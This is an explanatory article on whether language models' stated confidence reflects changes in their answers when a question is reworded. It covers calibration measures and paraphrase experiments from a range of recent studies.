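# Whether a language model's stated confidence tracks changes in its answers when a question is reworded

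## What stated confidence is, and what it should do when the answer changes

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models adapted for conversation. Stated confidence is any sign in the text of a reply of how certain the answer is, such as a percentage, a phrase like "almost certain", a hedge, or an assertion with no qualification. Most replies contain some sign of this kind.

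Suppose one person asks a chatbot, "In what year did the Mill Street bridge open?" and reads that it opened in 1912, with 90% confidence. Someone else asks, "The Mill Street bridge opened in which year?" and reads 1913, also with 90% confidence. (The bridge is invented.) Both questions are about the same fact, so the answers cannot both be right. This is a flip, a change in the answer's meaning and not just its phrasing. Neither person has reason to be suspicious, since each has seen only one answer, given with high confidence. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Position* about a family of failures in which each reply can look coherent alone and the problem appears only when someone compares replies to related inputs. Few users make that comparison, so the stated confidence is the only warning most of them could get.

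### How the wording gets into the answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one token to the reply, and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of a whole answer y to a question x as a product over its tokens:

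p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The x in this formula is the exact text of the question. Changing one word can change every factor in the product, even if a human reader sees no difference in meaning. A small shift in probability can be enough to change the answer. Suppose a year is a single token, and the first wording of the bridge question gives "1912" a probability of 0.49 and "1913" a probability of 0.46, while the second wording reverses the two figures. A system that always picks the most likely token will answer "1912" to the first wording and "1913" to the second, although each probability moved by only three percentage points.

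Many systems pick tokens partly at random, so even an identical question can get different answers. Rewording can also change answers without this randomness. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned it off and checked automatically that their paraphrases kept the meaning of the original questions. Wording still changed the outcome in up to 47% of question sets for the worst-affected model. They did not measure confidence. They suggest the likely reason is that equivalent questions land in different regions of a model's internal representation space and set off different attention patterns, which lead to different sequences of tokens, but they did not test this.

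A person who had told one colleague 1912 and another 1913 might remember doing so and begin to doubt, but a model in a fresh conversation has no memory of its earlier answer. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. A newer option stores that history for a few minutes, but only for one conversation. The developer can even include earlier "replies" that Claude never produced. An answer from one conversation therefore can't affect an answer in another unless the surrounding software copies it into the request.

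Low confidence in the second reply would therefore have to come from something present while the model answers that wording alone, such as a near-even split between "1912" and "1913" in the token probabilities, rather than from noticing the contradiction. Sometimes there is no such split. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly in every repeated try and put them in a new setting, for instance after a chatty message in the voice of a child with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those still had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The added message makes this more than a rewording, and certainty was measured from the model's probabilities and from repeated sampling, not from anything a user would read. Still, the result shows that a model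 can be sure of one answer in one context and sure of a different answer in another.

### Rewording, reframing and pushback

Researchers change a model's input in several ways, and results for one kind of change may not hold for the others. A rewording keeps the meaning of the question the same, as in the bridge example. A reframing changes the viewpoint, emphasis or premise but not the facts of the case. For example, two flatmates might each describe the same quarrel from their own side, or a user might reveal which answer they hope for. Pushback is a follow-up message in which the user doubts or contradicts the model's first answer.

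In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested how models respond to pushback. Once a model had answered a factual question correctly in two wordings, they pressed a false answer on it over up to four turns, from contradiction through confident assertion and insistence to an appeal to authority. In 46 cases where a small Llama model from Meta had accepted the false answer, they asked the original question again. The model answered correctly 16 times with the whole argument still in its input, and 42 times with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement before the final request. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not significant after statistical correction, so the size of the effect applies only to the Llama model. They measured changes in answers but did not measure stated confidence.

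Pushback gives the model a record of disagreement that it can take into account, while a reworded question in a fresh conversation does not. Pushback may also contain a real correction, in which case the answer should change. A reframing may bring out a consideration that deserves weight, at least in moral questions. But a factual question with one right answer still has the same right answer when only its wording changes, so if the model's answer flips, at least one of its replies was wrong.

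### The forms that confidence takes

Verbal confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is of an answer. The usual method is to ask for it separately, after the model answers. For example, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, ask the model only for the probability that its guess is correct. The model generates "90%" token by token, through the same process that generates an answer such as "1912", and nothing in that process forces the number to agree with the probability of the answer.

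Token-level confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, often adjusted for length. It exists whether or not anyone asks for it, but chatbot users normally don't see it. Hedging is the use of words such as "probably" or "I believe" to soften a claim, and it appears unprompted in ordinary replies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a blunt measure based on hedging, which counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. "It opened in 1912" is therefore a confident answer, even without any confidence language. This definition suits a reader's situation, because a wrong answer in that form gives no cue to check it.

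Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbal confidence, or the reverse, and that users depend on what they can read. Verbal confidence also depends on features of the answer that are unrelated to its truth. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) gave models fixed answers to rate and found that the rating of a correct answer changed with how it was written. A correct reference answer received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Models that had answered wrongly rated their own wrong answer about as highly as the correct one. These experiments varied the answer but not the wording of the question.

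### Calibration and its scores

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many answers. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time on answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers use several scores to measure calibration or something close to it, and each requires the model's confidence in each answer and a judgment of whether that answer was right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If group k holds nₖ answers with accuracy aₖ and mean confidence cₖ, then

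ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

and 0 is the best possible value. The Brier score works on single answers. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its overall level. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one.

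A small example shows how these measures differ. A model answers five questions at 90% confidence and gets four right, and answers another five at 60% and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is 0.225. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

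Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers but states 60% confidence in each. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.24, and its AUROC is 0.5, because a constant confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The second model is better by ECE, although a user can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the same situation with a model that always says 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, but they still want every benchmark to report calibration. Matta and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the constant predictor: calibration cannot serve as the main test of confidence. Their conclusion is the relevant one for rewording, since none of these scores compares what a model does with two versions of one question.

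### Three things that "tracking" can mean

To say that confidence tracks changes in the answer could mean any of three things, and a model can manage one without the others.

Question-level tracking means that a model is less confident on questions whose answers change when the question is reworded than on questions whose answers stay the same. For example, a model would show it by giving 55% confidence on the bridge question, where its answer changes, and 97% on the capital of France, where its answer stays the same. A user can learn from the lower confidence that the bridge answer may be unreliable, but not which version of it to prefer.

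Answer-level tracking means that different answers to the same question get different confidence, with the better-supported answer getting more. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, define the closest formal criteria. A confidence method should be robust (the same answer keeps its confidence when the prompt takes a different but equivalent form), stable (answers with the same meaning get the same confidence) and sensitive (answers with different meanings get confidences that differ by more than a small margin). None of the three requires knowing the right answer. A method can do well on calibration and still fail on sensitivity, and in their work a simulated estimator that ignored the answer entirely did so. Sensitivity is a weaker requirement than answer-level tracking because the confidences only have to differ, and the better-supported answer need not get the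 higher one.

Disclosure means that a reply includes a warning that the answer is unsettled, even though the user hasn't asked how confident the model is. An example is "probably 1912, though it may have been 1913". Good verbal confidence does not guarantee disclosure, because a model might answer 55% when asked for its confidence and still write "1912" with no hedge when not asked. Hedging in every reply would not count either, because a warning that is always present gives no information about a particular answer.

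### Ten wordings of one question

Suppose we ask the model the bridge question in ten equivalent wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and seven replies give 1912 while three give 1913, all with 90% stated confidence. Ten wordings is a reasonable number. Kim and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether some rewording would correct them, and found that samples of about ten paraphrases from a pool of 30 were enough to reproduce most of the labels from the full pool.

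Even without knowing when the bridge opened, we can tell that the model is overconfident by at least 20 points. If 1912 is right, seven of the ten replies are correct, so the model's stated confidence of 90% exceeds its accuracy of 70% by 20 points. If 1913 is right, accuracy is 30% and the excess is 60 points. If the bridge opened in some other year, every reply is wrong and the excess is 90 points.

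The argument generalises. Let c be the mean confidence over all the wordings of a question, a the accuracy, and m the majority share, which is the fraction of wordings that produce the most common answer. Faghih and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "mode share". If the answers exclude each other, at most one of them is right, so the right replies all belong to a single group, and no group is larger than m. It follows that a ≤ m, and therefore

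c − a ≥ c − m

Overconfidence is at least the mean confidence minus the majority share. This bound still holds when averaged over many questions, if each has the same number of wordings. It is also a lower bound on expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, and that average is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and mean accuracy.

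The bound applies only when the answers can't both be correct and the wordings mean the same thing. "1912" and "the early 1910s" can both be true, and a question such as "Name a river in France" has many right answers. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues computed mode share over grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted), so two different wrong years count as the same result. That can make the share larger than it would be over the answers themselves. The bound is still valid with such a share, but it is less sensitive.

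The bound also works in only one direction. It can show that a model is overconfident when its answers disagree, but passing the test doesn't show that its confidence is justified. A model that answers 1913 to all ten wordings has a majority share of 1, so it passes at any level of confidence, even if the bridge opened in 1912.

### Confidence should belong to the meaning of the question

There is a more basic complaint about the two replies at 90%, which does not depend on counting wordings. Matta and colleagues start from the idea that confidence is a degree of belief about the world. The bridge opened in some particular year, and the model's uncertainty concerns which year that was. Rewording the question does not touch this. So for any two prompts x and x′ with the same meaning, and any answer y, the reported confidence ĉ should satisfy

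ĉ(x, y) = ĉ(x′, y)

This property is called prompt semantic invariance. An estimator that violates it is responding to features of the text that don't affect the question's meaning.

Invariance alone does not rule out the bridge replies, because the model gave 90% for 1912 under one wording and 90% for 1913 under the other, and those are confidences in different answers. The replies conflict once we add normalization, the requirement that the confidences in all the rival answers to a question add up to 100%. If the 90% for 1912 carries over to the second wording, as it must under invariance, the model then holds 90% for 1912 and 90% for 1913, a total of 180%. Someone who used these confidences as betting prices would be certain to lose money. They would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the year was 1912 and another 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it was 1913, spending $1.80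 to collect at most one dollar.

A model does not need to remember other conversations to give coherent probabilities across them. If it had put 1912 at 60% every time, its two replies would have been consistent. The fact that they came from separate conversations explains how the contradiction arose, but that does not help the user. Matta and colleagues also reject it as a defence. They argue that separate prompts yield separate estimates of the same quantity, and that a person asked twice about tomorrow's weather would not be excused for giving contradictory odds.

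The requirement is difficult to measure. In their experiments on rewording, Matta and colleagues compared the highest confidence under one paraphrase with the highest under another, whatever the answers were. The bridge model gets a perfect score on that measure, since 90% minus 90% is zero. The same limitation applies to their finding that verbal confidence in their main test model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, moved by only 0.025 on average between paraphrases. They attribute the low figure to confidence being near 100% almost everywhere. Results were much worse on the normalization test, which repeated one wording 16 times and so involved no rewording. The confidences in the distinct answers should have added up to 1, but they missed that total by about 5 on average, roughly what happens when a model is nearly certain of each of six incompatible answers.

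### Calibrated on average, uninformative about the flip

A second model might flip between answers just as the bridge model does, seven replies to three, but state 70% whenever it answers 1912 and 30% whenever it answers 1913. These figures add up to 100% and do not depend on the wording, and a user who reads "1913, 30%" can tell that something else is more likely. The model's confidence is coherent, but its choice of answer is still erratic. On Matta and colleagues' account, a rational agent that wants to be right gives the answer it considers most probable, so a fully coherent model would answer 1912 every time, at 70%, and there would be no flip to track.

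Suppose there are many questions like this one, each with a seven-to-three split, and the majority answer is right on 70% of the questions and the minority answer on the other 30%. Accuracy over all replies is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Three models that give the same answers with different confidences would score as follows.

| Confidence in majority / minority answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
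|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 70% / 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 58% / 58% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The last two models are both perfectly calibrated, but only the 70/30 model shows answer-level tracking. The model that gives 58% for either answer could show question-level tracking if it gave 95% on questions where its answers hold, but its users still couldn't tell the stronger answer from the weaker. AUROC detects this difference between the models, but only with an answer key. Adding up the confidences in rival answers detects it without one, because 58% and 58% total 116%, and the total shouldn't exceed 100%.

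Even the original bridge model can pass a calibration test if the other questions offset its errors. Suppose 1912 is correct, and the test includes two more questions, each in ten wordings, which the model always answers correctly with 90% confidence. The model then gets 27 of 30 replies right, or 90%, so its ECE is 0 even though it gave its three wrong replies of 1913 the same confidence as the correct ones.

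## Calibration tests that ask each question in one wording

In most studies of stated confidence, researchers ask a model each question once, ask how sure it is, and check its answer against a key. These tests don't measure whether the answer changes when the question is reworded. They are still relevant, because if a model's stated confidence is far from its accuracy in this simple case, it is unlikely to help predict those changes.

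### Early results, 2022 to 2024

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues measured the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being true, and its estimate of whether it knows the answer. They found that models could sometimes judge their own answers this way. The same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that a model can learn to state calibrated confidence. Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that this special training was not always necessary, because for chatbots already trained on human feedback, asking for confidence as a number could give better calibration than probabilities taken from the model's output.

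Broader tests were less favourable. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models were systematically overconfident, that the prompt had large effects, and that no single way of asking was best. Xiong and colleagues also found that agreement among repeated answers was a better guide than stated confidence.

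Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, may be one cause of poor calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model before and after this training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the finding that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards, even when their accuracy improves. The GPT-4 result was about the probabilities of answer letters, so it doesn't show whether the confidence numbers a chatbot states also become less well calibrated.

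### Small open models

Some of the largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from small models on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited publicly downloadable models with one to eight billion parameters. Their main confidence results cover five chat models. Each model answered the same 500 questions from each of five tests, with five versions of the prompt around each question. After each answer, a follow-up message with fixed wording asked for the model's confidence as a decimal.

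On MMLU-Pro, a hard academic test with ten options per question, the five models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their verbal confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token-level confidence in the same answers.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token-level | ECE, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
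| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.19 | 0.61 |

Models that were wrong on more than two-thirds of the questions stated an average confidence above 80%. Llama is the starkest case, because its token-level confidence was roughly right but the number it gave when asked was not. Gemma's token-level confidence was also far too high, so its overconfidence wasn't limited to the number it stated. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, all five models remained overconfident, and four changed by less than 10 points.

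On the four easier tests, which included judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news stories by topic, verbal confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token-level confidence and sometimes worse. A model that states 90% confidence regardless of difficulty would produce much the same pattern, since 90% is about right on an easy test but far too high on a hard one.

Mistral gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the film reviews with one version of the prompt, but usually gave one with three of the other versions. The request for confidence was the same in every version, so the wording of the question can affect whether a model states its confidence, as well as how high that confidence is.

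### Which token probability?

Token-level confidence sounds like a single quantity that a researcher can simply read off the model. In practice there are several ways to compute it, and the choice can change the result. On a multiple-choice test, one option is to use the probability P(ℓ*) that the model gives to its chosen letter ℓ* as the first token of the reply. Another is to divide that by the total probability of all the valid letters:

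P(ℓ*) / Σ P(ℓ), summed over the valid letters ℓ

The two formulas differ because a reply can begin with something other than an answer letter. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.30, the other three letters 0.05 each, and "The" and other openings the remaining 0.55. The first formula gives a confidence of 30%. The second divides 0.30 by the four letters' total of 0.45, which gives 67%. If the model is right on about two-thirds of such questions, it looks badly underconfident under the first formula and well calibrated under the second.

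Karmakar and Chatterjee used both formulas to compute ECE from the same answers, for 125 combinations of model, test and prompt version. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in about a quarter of cases. In the most extreme case, where Mistral judged film reviews under a prompt with a different answer-format instruction, ECE was 0.891 with the first formula and 0.066 with the second. The average difference was largest, at 0.247, when the prompt included three worked examples.

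The choice of formula does not explain why verbal confidence exceeded token-level confidence on MMLU-Pro. The figures above use the second formula, which never gives a lower token-level confidence than the first, so the first would have produced a gap at least as large.

Token-level confidence also depends on the text placed before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested five open models on each of four question-answering datasets. Each model gave an answer and stated a numerical confidence in one reply. The experiment then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed, and computed the answer's token-level confidence in different contexts. This token-level confidence averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability.

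Some increase is expected, since a model should find its own answer more probable in the context where it wrote it, but the ranking of the answers also changed. The AUROC of token-level confidence averaged 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the full prompt. The AUROC of verbal confidence was 0.702 in both cases, because the stated numbers had not changed. Verbal confidence therefore separated right from wrong answers better than token-level confidence after the bare question, but worse after the full prompt. The better signal by AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, by a margin that statistical noise is unlikely to explain. The better signal by ECE also changed in 8. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, and the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

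These results may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether token-level or verbal confidence is better. Some computed token probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer, others used a prompt that also asked for confidence, and some did not specify the prompt. For a system that checks its own answers, the prompt that produced the answer is the sensible choice, and with that prompt token-level confidence did better on average. This is of little use to chatbot users because they see only verbal confidence.

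The two signals are also only weakly correlated across individual answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of only 0.135 within a given model, task and prompt. The stated number would therefore often not reflect a near-even split in the token probabilities, like the one in the bridge example.

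One reason is that many chat-tuned models have token probabilities close to 1 and also state high confidence, so neither measure varies much, which limits how strongly they can correlate. Zhang and colleagues also found that verbal confidence was worse calibrated in chat-tuned models than in their untuned counterparts, with an average ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. This extends the GPT-4 finding to verbal confidence, but the prompts also differed, with the untuned models receiving two worked examples and the chat-tuned models receiving instructions about the format.

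### When only the confidence question is reworded

The bridge model from the previous section changed its answer while its confidence stayed at 90%. A model's confidence can also change while its answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and dropped one whose answer was in dispute. They kept each model's answers fixed and asked in three equivalent ways how likely each answer was to be right. In the original wording, they asked for the probability that the answer was true. In the two alternatives, they asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100, and for the probability of being incorrect, which they subtracted from 1.

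Compared with the original version, the ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Between four and nine of the 99 answers (4.0% to 9.1%) crossed a threshold of 0.8. An application that showed users only answers rated 0.8 or higher would have shown or hidden those answers depending on its own phrasing. Some of the movement in Claude's ratings may come from random sampling, which the researchers could not turn off. They did turn it off for DeepSeek, which had the largest shift.

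Kale's *Look It Up* (2026) put 100 factual questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using one wording of each question but two wordings of the request for confidence. The two sets of confidence ratings correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude without web search, and at 0.84 and 0.86 with it.

The two findings are compatible. Correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together, so shifting all of them by the same amount doesn't affect it. If the second wording had lowered every rating by 15 points, the correlation would have been 1, yet every answer rated from 80% to just under 95% would have dropped below the threshold. Kale's prompt asked for the answer and the confidence together, so some answers may have changed along with the ratings. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's ratings put answers in a fairly stable order, but the exact numbers depend on how the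 prompt asks for them.

Meyer and colleagues also found that verbal confidence can be quite informative. When the models gave a number along with the answer, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, and an ECE below 0.05 for both. However, these figures are based on only nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Claude.

They also depended on careful grading. Automatic matching had marked seven correct answers wrong, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". When a correct answer given with high confidence is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident. Karmakar and Chatterjee had a larger problem of this kind on a science test. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, their grader looked for the answer in the first character of the reply, and average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Regrading the same replies recovered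 nearly all of the lost accuracy.

### Has overconfidence shrunk in the newest models?

Most of the evidence on this comes from outside researchers, because developers have published little. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey.

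The best recent models do well on these tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some designed to be answerable only by someone who had been at a particular place. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Claude was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

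Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, scored worst at 0.367. Larger models scored better within each generation, but a small new model can still score worse than an older large one. The pattern within generations fits Xiong and colleagues' earlier finding that calibration tends to improve with capability.

Kale's results without web search are also fairly good, with an ECE of 0.10 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With search turned on, ECE rose to 0.17 and 0.21 respectively, even though accuracy improved. Kale attributes the rise to overconfidence, but overconfidence alone cannot produce GPT-5's ECE of 0.17. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of answers that are wrong, which was 9.3% for GPT-5 with search. Either GPT-5 was underconfident in some of its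 answers, or the ECE and the accuracy cover different sets of questions.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compares two newer models' confidence with their accuracy on questions about financial documents. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or more, averaging 98.5%, but the grader marked only 83% of them correct. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence in that range, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were correct. Of its 20 answers with confidence in the 80s, only 13 were correct.

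Sánchez works for a company that is developing this kind of audit, and the test had just 41 questions, each asked three times. The grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, so GPT-5.6 Sol's real gap is probably smaller than 15 points. The narrow range of its confidence is a problem regardless of the grading, because users have little chance of noticing which answers are less reliable if a model almost never states confidence below 90%.

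The longest public record comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by academic experts. Its calibration error is a relative of ECE that squares the gap in each group of answers before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − cₖ)² )

When *Humanity's Last Exam* first came out, the models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. By August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the test scored 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50 points. In a later table on Scale Labs' page for the test, the most accurate model scored 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39 points.

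Calibration error tends to fall when accuracy rises, even if the model's stated confidence doesn't drop, so this apparent steady progress may reflect higher accuracy alone. A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. The last column below gives each model's share of wrong answers for comparison. The Gemini row comes from an encyclopedia article on the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale AI's results from February 2026.

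| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Lowest error, August 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Most accurate, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Lowest error, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |

By this comparison, the most accurate model in the late 2026 table is not much better calibrated than one that always claims certainty, and the leader of August 2025 was further from that extreme. The model with an error of 20 shows real progress, with almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and less than half the calibration error.

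Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 also did best on *ConfidenceBench*, but Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 46 on Humanity's Last Exam. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could submit only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which favours questions where a plausible answer is wrong. Some of the answer key may also be wrong. According to the encyclopedia article, an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

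Models can also rate their chances of solving a problem before they attempt it, which differs from rating their confidence in an answer they have already given. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its odds for each. After an audit, they kept 87 and asked the model to resolve them. The odds had an AUROC of 0.714, which made them a useful but far from dependable guide to which attempts would succeed.

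Overconfidence has shrunk in some of the best models, most clearly on questions of ordinary difficulty, but it remains large on very hard questions. A model's release date is a poor guide to how far to trust its stated confidence.

### The same score with and without flips

Even a perfect result on these tests would not show whether a model's answers change when questions are reworded. Two models could each answer 100 questions and state 80% confidence every time. The first gives the same answer to a question however it is worded, and is right on 80 of the 100. The second answers every question correctly in eight of its ten wordings, with its errors spread evenly across the wordings, so it also gets 80 right whichever wording the test uses.

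In any single wording, both models have an accuracy of 80%, an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.5, so calibration scores can't be used to tell them apart. But rewording a question never changes the first model's answer, while it can change the second model's answer to any question.

Real models make some errors consistently and others only some of the time. Meyer and colleagues asked each of their trivia questions three more times in the same words. All three new replies repeated the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. This also limits the use of agreement between replies as an alternative to stated confidence, because a model with a misconception can give the same wrong answer every time.

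In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro differed by 18.8 points between the best and worst of four prompt versions. Every version used the same 500 questions, so at least 94 answers changed between right and wrong. One version added worked examples, which is more than a rewording. Mistral's accuracy differed by only 1.4 points, but many of its answers could still have changed, because accuracy stays the same if a new prompt corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others. The audit's averages for each prompt version cannot show whether confidence was lower on the questions whose answers changed between right and wrong.

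A high AUROC in one wording is some evidence, but not proof, that a model is less confident in answers that change when the question is reworded. If a factual question gets two different answers, at least one is wrong, and a model that gives its wrong answers lower confidence might do so for some of these. But the low ratings could all be on questions where the model gives the same wrong answer in every wording, while the answers that change are still rated at 90%.

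## Experiments that reword factual and mathematical questions

Researchers measure how often rewording changes a model's answer by asking the same question several times in different words. Most of these studies don't record the model's confidence, but they still show how common answer changes are. They also suggest an alternative to stated confidence, because agreement between a model's answers is some evidence of how accurately it can answer questions on the subject.

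### Thirteen models and four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using 13 models. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini), and the other nine were downloadable Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers randomly sampled questions from four benchmarks: 1,129 from SimpleQA, which asks for short and often obscure facts; 511 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; 989 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K; and 152 harder mathematics problems from MATH-500.

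The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to write the paraphrases. They used some prompts to change a question's structure, for example by reordering clauses or using synonyms, and others to change its tone, for example to formal, casual or polite. They dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and another model checked that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. On GSM8K, this left about eight paraphrases per question.

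Each model answered every wording with random sampling turned off. For the factual questions, a panel of four models graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Average accuracy on the paraphrases was mostly within five points of accuracy on the original questions, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Grades on individual questions were much less stable. In the worst case, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases on 23% of questions, a measure Faghih and colleagues call the mismatch rate. The 47% figure given earlier is the largest share of paraphrase sets with at least two different grades.

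Those maximums come from small Qwen models. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, had a mismatch rate of 14% on SimpleQA and 9% on TruthfulQA. Another measure is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get different grades, which is closer to what happens when two users phrase the same question differently. For GPT-4.1, it was 14% on SimpleQA, 10% on TruthfulQA, 8% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH-500.

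### How flips cancel out

The averages stayed stable because changes in individual answers offset each other. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of 1,040 questions right in the original wording and 38.4% right by majority vote across the paraphrases. The published flip rates imply that about 45 questions went from right to not right and about 46 went the other way, so accuracy alone would show a difference of only one question.

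These two-way changes are also evidence against the simple explanation that answers flip because models have memorised benchmark questions in their original wording. Memorisation could explain why rewording makes some correct answers wrong, but not why it makes just as many wrong answers correct.

A grade can change without the answer flipping, as when a model gives a wrong year for one wording and says it doesn't know for another. The second reply at least warns the user. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting grades on 47% of SimpleQA paraphrase sets but was right on at least one wording for only 2.4% of questions, so nearly all of its conflicts were between wrong answers and non-answers.

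Grading also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, so Faghih and colleagues compared the numerical answers on GSM8K as well. For the smallest Qwen model, an average of 84% of a question's wordings received the most common grade, but only 67% produced the most common number. GPT-4.1 made few errors, so its two figures were almost equal, at 95% and 94%.

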